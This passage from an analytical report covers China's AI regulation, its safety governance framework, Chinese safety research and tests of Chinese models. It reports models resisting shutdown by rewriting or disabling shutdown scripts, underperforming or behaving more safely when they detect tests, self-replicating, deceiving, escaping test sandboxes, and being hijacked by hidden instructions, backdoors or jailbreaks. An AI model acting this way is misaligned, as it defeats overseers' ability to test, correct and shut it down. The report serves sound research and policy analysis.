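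The final text fits Sheehan's account of pushback from officials concerned with growth. Its new signatories included the state planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, it had new articles on encouraging innovation, and its title now included the word "interim". The CAC did not publish the comments it received, so scholars have to reconstruct the bargaining from interviews and from comparing the two versions. They can see which clauses were softened or dropped, but not who asked for each change. American agencies normally post comments on a proposed rule online, so anyone can see which company objected to which clause. Chinese officials may argue just as hard, but outsiders have much less chance to take part or to learn whose view prevailed.

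Some of the deleted requirements were impossible to meet. No company can guarantee that everything a language model writes is true, so dropping that clause did the public little harm. The three-month deadline was more useful, because it would have forced companies to fix a model and not just filter its answers.

The exemption for unreleased models matters most for severe risks. A model could break out of its test environment, or help an employee build a weapon, before its developer releases it. The April draft also applied to public services, so it did not regulate laboratories closely either, but the July text made the exemption explicit.

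### Two rules that became stricter

Chinese regulators do not always give way to industry. In December 2025 they published draft rules for AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship or romance) and issued the final version on 10 April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) compares the two texts.

Companies got several concessions. The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and leave out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation when a user talked about suicide. A service with millions of users would need a large staff on call to do that. The final rules instead require services to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

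The rules do, however, protect children more than the draft did. Companies must offer separate modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They may not provide minors with virtual partners or family members, or generate content for minors that could lead them to imitate unsafe behaviour.

The ban on virtual partners for minors is restraint in the full sense, because the state removed a product from part of the market because of a danger, and companies lost customers. The ban refutes the no-effect version of the claim for consumer AI, but not for weapons or the most capable models, where caution could weaken China's standing against the United States.

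On 2 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures on ethics review that regulate laboratories more closely. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". The final version dropped those words and barred an outside review centre from doing both reviews of the same project.

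These measures partly fill the gap left by the 2023 rules, because they require a committee to review research that the public may never use. But a committee may be reluctant to stop its own institution's most valuable project. As AI Safety in China notes, much also depends on supporting standards that government-linked institutes have yet to write, including standards for risk assessment and reviewers' skills.

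### Export controls

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed expanding the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only under restrictions. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited part of the list and 26 to the restricted part. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) distinguishes this proposal from a registration rule that took effect the same day.

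The controls came out of months of closed-door talks, which the Commerce Ministry had led since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options discussed ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Registration seems to have been quick. On 22 October a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it, which allowed them to release models openly and license them abroad. The same account said the proposed controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) distinguishes using a service from transferring the technology behind it.

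Officials gave safety as one of their reasons, citing concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The exemption for online services is compatible with that concern, because a company can monitor its online customers and cut them off, but it can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them.

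A government that wanted to keep valuable technology from rivals would draw the line in the same place, and the rest of the list fits that motive better than it fits concern about safety. The list includes solar technology, which poses no risk of escaping human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also presents the proposal as part of the competition with Washington. The controls would be better evidence of concern about safety if officials released or held back models according to their dangerous capabilities.

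They also limit only where a Chinese model goes and leave companies free to build it. But they do change how the state treats open models. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek described China's rules as exempting both research and the open release of models. A year later, the state has a checkpoint for at least some open releases, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that stricter treatment of some models may follow.

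### The AI law that China has not passed

All these rules cover particular products or transfers. China has no general AI law, and its legal scholars disagree about whether it needs one. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for such a law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer. Three groups of scholars have written their own drafts.

Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has revised its "model law" several times. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law published a rival draft in 2024. Both texts are about 30 pages long and would regulate AI comprehensively. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would set principles and leave the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, wanted separate statutes on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI.

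Extreme risks have become more prominent in this work. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou's group outlined a new version in early 2026 that would require developers to monitor and assess their models for catastrophes from loss of control or a chain of failures. The rival group called for emergency procedures and for rules on who is responsible for extreme risks.

Zhou has gone further in an academic essay. He wants the State Council to be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a high-risk AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse, because a superintelligent system might threaten human survival. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. His argument is more evidence against the version of the claim that says there is no debate.

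His proposal also suggests that no existing statute clearly grants this power. In practice the party could probably stop a company without such a statute, as it did when it blocked the sale of Manus. A statutory power would still help, because officials would know in advance who had to decide and on what grounds.

Opponents of a general law have prevailed so far. Two state media articles argued in April 2026 that the conditions for one were "not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Zhou himself concedes that China's lawyers have reached no consensus. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judged in 2025 that much of the academic debate had limited influence on policy. In August 2026, however, the Foreign Ministry's Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its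 research into broader AI legislation.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Since 2024 the CAC has set out most of its thinking about severe risks in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document that TC260 publishes under the CAC's guidance. TC260 has issued a new version every September. Each version classifies the risks of AI and recommends technical and administrative measures against them.

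Its treatment of loss of control has changed from speculating about the future to describing what models already do. Version 1.0 said that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. Version 2.0 warned that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It also added "preventing loss of control" to the document's governing principles and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to existential risks one of the most important changes.

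TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It lists this behaviour among the ordinary faults of models, alongside invented facts. A separate box describes reported cases in which models disabled the script meant to shut them down, performed badly on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and intruded into real systems. The preface adds that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of this will exceed human foresight and control.

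The box attributes its cases to industry reports and names no model or company. Like PLA writers, the drafters seem to have relied heavily on evidence from abroad. They also repeated Xi's July 2026 statement that AI should always remain under human control.

Coverage of weapons has grown more detailed as well. Version 1.0 listed the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but AI Safety in China observed at the time that it recommended few measures against these dangers. Version 2.0 warned that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks. It warns that people could direct complex attacks in everyday language, or build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. It also describes an agent with a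 legitimate task that attacks another system, without being instructed to, because this helps it finish the task.

Version 3.0 warns that in groups of robots, including "unmanned clusters", one machine may go out of control, the group may behave in ways nobody designed, and failures may spread from one machine to the next. The passage is about warehouses, traffic and factories, but a PLA engineer would face the same faults in a drone swarm.

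TC260 has kept the same order of priorities in Version 3.0, which calls innovation and development in AI the "first priority" and treats preventing risks as the starting point and purpose of governance. Readers can find support in it for both rapid development and caution.

### How the framework can acquire force

No regulator can fine a company for ignoring the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is not compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The framework can also gain force through technical standards, which the CAC can apply when it reviews a model. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a plan for the standards needed to implement it, and those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025.

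The more extreme risks tend to drop out as principles are turned into detailed guidance. In September 2025, a week after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 issued a practice guide for AI emergencies. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, ranks them on four levels of severity, and tells companies to notify regulators of significant ones. Although TC260 had just made preventing loss of control a governing principle, the guide does not mention it, so a company following the guide would have no procedure for an agent that ignored a shutdown command.

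One reason may be that officials think these dangers are remote. In November 2025 a research institute under the industry ministry rated loss of control a "medium-low" priority, because it would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term.

The gap has since narrowed. In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who had called for an urgent shift towards safety research two years earlier. At the group's first meeting, he asked it to anticipate frontier risks. TC260 also published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most are everyday threats, such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, but the report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

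In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over its decisions. The guidelines came about 20 months after loss of control first appeared in the framework, which is fairly quick for a bureaucracy but slow compared with how fast companies release models.

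### Whether the rules reach the army

The 2023 rules apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The rules therefore do not apply when a laboratory tests an unreleased model, a bank gives a model to its own staff, or a PLA institute builds a chatbot for its analysts, even if the work starts from a model that the CAC has reviewed.

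China's legal system also separates military from civilian regulation more generally. Under the Legislation Law, the Central Military Commission makes the regulations that apply within the armed forces. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the commission, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. A civilian regulator such as the CAC therefore can't order the PLA to test or withdraw a system. The commission may have rules on military AI, but it has published none.

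The ethics measures of April 2026 apply to companies, so on paper a private contractor that writes targeting software should have its ethics committee review the project. It is not publicly known whether these committees ever see secret defence work.

The police and the security services are also largely outside these rules, because they mostly use their systems internally. The Ministry of Public Security helped issue the rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, so it is also one of the enforcers. The Nanjing scholars' draft has four articles that constrain the government's use of AI, and it would ban "large-scale unlawful surveillance". Because the ban is limited to "unlawful" surveillance, it would not cover surveillance that another law permits.

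Civilian rules may still have a small indirect effect. When a PLA unit builds a tool on a public model, the tool starts with whatever safety training the developer added to satisfy the CAC. But the unit's engineers can remove that training if they have the model's weights, and TC260 warns in version 3.0 that users can disable or weaken the safeguards of open models.

Military-civil fusion is meant to move technology from companies to the military, but no law extends the safety rules to the military's use of it. The rules are therefore good evidence that the Chinese state sometimes restrains its AI companies, but almost no evidence of what restrains the PLA.

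### Content control or safety

Sceptics argue that the rules exist to protect the party's control of information, and that foreigners mistake censorship for safety. Sorting the provisions by purpose shows how far they are right.

| Purpose | Examples | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Content control | Upholding core socialist values; promoting "mainstream" values in recommendations | Yes |
| Protection of users and workers | Couriers' hours and pay; fair prices; the ban on virtual partners for minors | Yes |
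| Technical safety | Detecting and blocking an agent's improper behaviour; circuit breakers; keeping weapons knowledge out of training data | Mostly not; these are in guidelines and the framework |
| Content control and safety together | Labels on synthetic media; registering algorithms; stopping and correcting forbidden output | Yes |

The objection is strongest on severe technical risks, which matter most for the race argument. The provisions on these risks are mostly advice, while those on political content have the force of law. Sheehan and Singer similarly judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Testing follows the same pattern. The industry ministry's institute found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, whereas Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic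 laws, policies and values.

However, the objection does not apply to all the rules. Rules on couriers' rest breaks have little to do with censorship. Labels on synthetic media help the party trace rumours, but they also help a pensioner recognise a fake video call from a grandchild.

Some content controls make models safer directly. TC260's emergency guide classes the sharing of hacking techniques by an AI as a "content security" incident, the same category as forbidden speech. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown can also stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent, and the CAC's review gives companies a reason to have a filter that works.

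That overlap ends when AI starts to take actions. An agent could copy itself to another server or disable its own shutdown script without writing anything forbidden, and a bank of test questions would not reveal the problem. Not every *anquan* risk in version 3.0 is about keeping AI under control. One is that foreign export controls could cut off China's supply of chips.

The CAC's veto over public releases is nevertheless a power that a regulator of dangerous models would need, but the CAC lacks enough of the right tests. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that when version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's own technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

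## Technical safety research and who carries it out

Researchers will have to develop the tests that the CAC lacks. A growing number of researchers in China work on frontier AI safety, the technical study of severe risks from the most capable general models. Almost all the figures on their output come from Concordia AI. Ng, a Concordia employee, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance.

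### How many papers there are

For its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia gathered papers and preprints from April 2023 onwards with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It kept only research on frontier models, by which it meant mainly large general models and AI for scientific research. This made the list more reliable but left out many safety papers based on experiments with smaller models. Concordia also excluded autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks, so readers can't tell from its counts whether anyone in the PLA studies safety.

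| Period | Papers a month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The last two figures are from Concordia's July 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April 2026 count is nearly four times the 2024 average, but comparing a single month with an average is risky. Researchers tend to post papers around conference deadlines, and counts of this size would vary by six to eight papers a month by chance alone. The growth is real, but its exact rate is uncertain.

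In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the host uses Concordia's database to put output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, so April was probably not an outlier. The host also says output has risen more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Measured from Concordia's published average of six, the increase is a little under tenfold.

The number of Chinese safety papers may have grown partly because China publishes more AI research of every kind. Chinese authors produce tens of thousands of AI papers a year. At April's pace, about 700 of these, a few per cent at most, would meet Concordia's definition of frontier safety. Nobody has published a count of all Chinese AI papers that uses the same rules, so it isn't clear whether the share about safety has grown.

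International comparisons are even less reliable. The podcast's host estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. Depending on where in that range the true figure lies, China has either caught up or is several times behind. A sound comparison would apply Concordia's rules to American papers.

### Concordia as a source

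Concordia AI also takes part in the field it measures. The contents page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, lists a safety forum that Concordia hosts at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and Concordia's own tests of frontier models. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Concordia worked with Shanghai AI Lab on a framework for managing severe risks. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

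An organisation that brings Chinese and foreign researchers together has a reason to find plenty of Chinese research worth discussing. This could affect which research it selects, because its rules require someone to judge what counts as a "substantial" contribution or as relevant to safety.

Concordia publishes its list of papers, so readers can check a sample. It also reports unfavourable findings about the field. In 2024 it removed five groups from its list of important research groups because they had published too little relevant work, and it found few papers on how frontier models work internally. In August 2026 it announced that its risk scores for leading models had risen severalfold. Concordia probably counts the papers honestly, but its counts are still one interested organisation's estimate.

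Concordia calls a research group "key" if at least one member is among the last two or three authors, where senior researchers are usually listed, on three or more papers. It found 11 key groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026, and 20 of the 28 were at universities. If Concordia kept the threshold at three papers, some of the increase follows automatically from the growth in papers. A group that published two papers in 2024 and three in 2026 would be newly counted as key without having changed much.

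### What the papers investigate

One of the best-known Chinese papers on loss of control is *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai. The researchers tested an open model from Meta and one from Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, and told it to make a copy of itself. A trial counted as a success only if it produced a separate, running copy. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine.

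Ten trials are too few to rank the two models. The researchers also asked the models to copy themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether they would do it unprompted. And a model that can copy itself on a machine it already runs on may still be unable to break into another one. But an AI that could copy itself would be harder to shut down, and the paper showed that models anyone could download already had part of that ability.

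Another Fudan paper, *Evaluation Faking* (2025), reports that AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and then behave more safely. The researchers first noticed this in a reasoning model, then tested a range of models and found it more often in larger ones and in those that reason at length. Giving a system a basic memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and raised its safety score by 19 per cent. A high score may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests, which is a problem for any regulator that relies on a bank of test questions.

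Alignment research aims to make a model's goals, or at least its behaviour, match what people intend. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University works on "weak-to-strong correction", in which a small model learns to edit the answers of a larger one. The group tested its small model with eleven other models and reported that the edited answers were more helpful and less harmful on average. This is a modest step towards answering a question that Rong and Hu raised in the PLA Daily: whether a less intelligent party can supervise a more intelligent one. The step is modest because people could still judge the edited answers themselves, which they may be unable to do with a much more capable system.

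Researchers who study misuse test whether a model would help someone do harm. SALAD-Bench, a test set from Shanghai AI Lab, includes more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on critical infrastructure. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested coding models in late 2025 and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This result is unwelcome for the ministry because its main job is to promote the industry.

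Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the weakest area in 2024. Concordia thought this was partly because much of the work used models too small to qualify for its list. In one paper on the list, researchers at Peking University gave language models short stories in which a character believed something true or false. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could identify what the character believed. Altering that activity changed the models' answers about beliefs, so the models were using this information to answer. A similar method might one day detect when a model gives an answer that its internal activity represents as false, though identifying a character's belief in a short story is much easier.

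More recent papers study behaviour closer to what worries safety researchers most. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) starts from the difference between a model that complies on the surface and one whose internal representations match its conduct. AI Safety in China describes other papers from spring 2026 on agents that put finishing a task before safety, or disguise actions their users would not want.

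### The institutes and their powers

Most of this research comes from universities, but a handful of institutes speak for the field in public and advise the government.

| Institution | Backing | Role in safety | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government | Research and benchmarks | None |
| CAICT | Industry ministry | Tests and risk reports | Indirect, through an industry alliance |
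| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Government support, on unclear terms | Speaks for China abroad; advises the government | None |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Government | Research and tests | None |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | City of Beijing | Appears to test Chinese models | None known |

Shanghai AI Lab is the largest single contributor, and its researchers wrote or co-wrote about one paper in ten. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes the laboratory as existing mainly to support Chinese industry and make technical breakthroughs; safety is not its stated purpose. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed in 2024 that safety and capability should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. Many Chinese researchers have adopted the image, and they don't much dispute that China is currently below the line, with safety lagging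 behind capability. The proposal doesn't require a laboratory to slow down, since it could also return to the line by speeding up its safety work.

CAICT has more influence over companies because it leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which the seventeen companies signed their pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024. Its tests are voluntary, and *ChinAI #351* reports that companies were invited to register for its first round of assessments in 2026. A company that expects a bad result can stay away, so the published results probably make the industry look safer than it is.

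CnAISDA has a different role from the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents, describes it as a coalition of existing bodies that represents China abroad and advises the government. It doesn't appear set up to test models itself, although several of its members do, and it has imposed no requirements on developers.

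The association came about through scientists pushing the state as well as the state pushing scientists. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national safety institute. Rival groups then bid to become the institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent it. The government avoided choosing a winner by backing a network, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but its English name puts safety before development.

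Singer and colleagues think Beijing supported the network mainly to gain a seat in international discussions. They also think the experts involved are sincerely worried and, based on a speech by Xi, may be influencing the leadership. If both judgements are right, the scientists got their institute by offering the government something it wanted other than safety. People in any country often win policy arguments this way, but it leaves the institute weak when safety and growth conflict.

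The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works for the city government. Its director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Shanghai's government set up a similar body in July 2024, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had found no news of its activity by the end of that year. In July 2026 Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub, which plans to send students abroad and host foreign researchers.

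### Who pays, and the links to defence

The state pays for most of this work, directly through the institutes or indirectly through public universities. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote about the subject for the newsletter ChinaTalk, as saying that independent groups have "basically no money". Chinese charities received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but there are no figures for how much of that supported AI safety.

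Foreign donors can't easily fund safety research in China. Chinese law requires foreign charities to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, which must receive the money and account for it separately. Foreign philanthropy therefore probably doesn't explain the growth in safety papers. The rules also mean that China has little equivalent to the American non-profits in which a few people with an unpopular idea can get years of support from a rich patron. Chinese safety researchers mostly depend on institutions that the Communist Party supervises, and university presidents are generally party officials. Researchers can warn about AI escaping human control, but calling for limits on the PLA would be much riskier.

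There are few documented ties to defence. One member of CnAISDA, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry and has an arm that serves the military industry. That arm says it offers testing and helps turn the products of "military-civilian innovation" into usable goods. Singer and colleagues found the center's membership surprising because the center has little to do with AI, and suggest that it provides administrative support or represents industry's interests.

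CnAISDA uses the address and telephone number of Tsinghua, whose vice-president gave the 2018 speech on collaboration with the military that Axios reported. Researchers at Beihang University, one of seven universities under the industry ministry with deep roots in the defence industry, worked with colleagues from Tsinghua on *DeceptionBench* (2025), which tests whether models deceive people in 150 scenarios, from healthcare to education. They found that rewards and pressure made deception more common.

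These links show that safety research and defence work share institutions, but not that safety researchers advise weapons designers or that their work is a cover for something else. American universities also carry out both kinds of research, and a model that deceives its users would be a problem for both hospitals and armies.

### How urgent is loss of control?

In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Jeffrey Ding, who said in 2019 that debate over AI ethics was off limits for Chinese scientists, now translates such reports for English-speaking readers, including one from CAICT that he presents in *ChinAI #343*.

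Several of the scientists behind CnAISDA take a much graver view. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan co-wrote an article in *Science* that year warning of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. CAICT is also a member of the CnAISDA network, so the disagreement is within China's safety institute.

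The two sides seem to agree on how bad the outcome would be and to differ on how soon it could happen and how early to prepare. If officials scored each danger from one to five for likelihood and severity, then multiplied the scores, fraud with faked voices might get 5 × 2 = 10 and loss of control 1 × 5 = 5. These numbers are invented, and CAICT may have used another method, but no short scale can show that losing control of AI might be thousands of times worse than a wave of fraud.

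CAICT's ranking is defensible because regulators have limited staff, fraud is harming people now, and forecasts about future AI have often been wrong. But it relies on there being time to act once the danger is closer, and safeguards may take years to develop. It also depends on judging how models behave, and the Fudan work on evaluation faking is a reason to doubt reassuring test results.

AI Safety in China reports that, despite its ranking, CAICT added loss of control and deception to its safety benchmark in February 2026, three months after the report. This was a small change in practice, and there is no evidence that the scientists' warnings prompted it.

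The security services have other priorities. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) describes an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger party leadership, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not call for slower development. SCSP, an American think tank that focuses on competition with China, judges that the scientists worried about frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

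### What a rising number of papers proves

The papers are strong evidence that some people in China discuss severe AI risks, but weaker evidence that they are worried about them, because researchers also choose subjects that help them publish and win grants. Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026) reports on an index in which research from mainland China was the most concentrated on popular topics, while American research covered a wider range. If safety has become popular, some of the growth in safety papers may come from researchers who are following the trend and will later move to other topics.

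Much of the Chinese interest in AI safety research follows foreign examples. At the opening of the Tsinghua hub, speakers named safety centres in Berkeley and London as models to follow and credited American and British groups in their slides for earlier work. Popular Chinese technology media also treat Western warnings about AI respectfully. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential WeChat account published an earnest summary of an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after the essay appeared.

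Chinese researchers' concern can be sincere even when they follow foreign work, since scientists everywhere build on one another's results. They also haven't adopted all of the culture around that work. A professor who had published widely on AI safety asked the podcast's host whether Americans really discussed their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch, and said that colleagues in China did not.

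Researchers' willingness to publish results that embarrass their own side is a better test of their sincerity. The Fudan team reported that Alibaba's model copied itself more often than Meta's, and CAICT reported that most of the coding models it tested had weak safeguards. Neither result helped the image of China or its companies. Researchers who only wanted to follow a trend could have tested only foreign models.

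The influence of university safety research on companies is harder to find. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observe that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), nine leading Chinese companies had released 857 models by mid-September 2026 but had published safety results for only 31. Companies may test in private, but publishing results has not become routine, despite the growing number of university safety papers.

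Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing models often lack the power to act, while those with the power lack the expertise. The US government's process for evaluating the cyber abilities of models, which an executive order began in June 2026, is voluntary.

The safety research most likely to reach the PLA may not lead to restraint. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat's AI team showed that an attacker could plant hidden triggers in AI agents and make them misbehave while shopping online or using software tools. Other Chinese groups study how altered images fool models that interpret pictures. Defence researchers have worried about both kinds of attack for years, because an enemy could use them against Chinese weapons. The PLA therefore has good reason to adopt this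 work, but doing so would make its weapons harder to fool, and commanders might then trust them with more tasks.

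## How Chinese laboratories act and how their models test

University papers on safety do not bind the companies that build China's leading models. The models' behavior in tests and what the companies have withheld from the public are clearer evidence of how those companies treat safety.

### What testers have found

Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that gives leading models from several countries a "risk index" in each of four fields: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The index compares what a model can do in a dangerous field with how reliably it avoids doing harm. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the first results from 2025, reports that the highest index on record rose within a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The indices of the American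 GPT and Claude models stayed low in all four fields. Those of the DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Qwen models rose early and then fell back.

In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it announced a severalfold rise in the indices, which took several models across a key threshold.

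A model's safeguards can improve while its risk rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester scores risk by multiplying a model's ability at a dangerous task, on a scale of 100, by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model with an ability of 30 that fails to refuse half of them scores 15. If its successor has an ability of 90 and fails to refuse only a third, the score doubles to 30 despite the better safeguards. The example also shows how much an index depends on its design. Concordia announced the severalfold rise weeks after launching version 2.0 of its platform, so a comparison with earlier indices is sound only if both versions use the same tests and formula.

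CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, tested 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to *AI Safety in China #24*, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time.

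ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT left company and model names out of most of its results. Customers therefore couldn't avoid the two high-risk models, and their developers had less reason to fix them.

In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It did better against "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, though attacks that adapted to the model worked sooner on GLM-5.2 than on closed American models.

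The hijacking result suggests that Chinese models should not be treated as a single group. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2 showed no such weakness when tested on the public attacks.

Company grades don't consistently differ by country either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first and gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The grades depend on published safety frameworks, governance and transparency as well as test results, so a secretive company could fail even if its models behaved well.

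### How the set-up changes the result

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards in two ways and got nearly opposite results. When the testers sent 30 openly malicious requests, the model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training). When they gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) without mentioning a malicious purpose, it never refused.

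CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai applies to its online service, because it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. In the safeguard tests, the American models kept the filters that ordinary customers encounter. This comparison is fair for assessing the risk from criminals, who can also download the weights, but it probably exaggerates the gap for people who use Z.ai's website.

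Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how much guardrail filters can affect test results. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, but Concordia designed and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 per cent of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. Attacks that adapted to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points.

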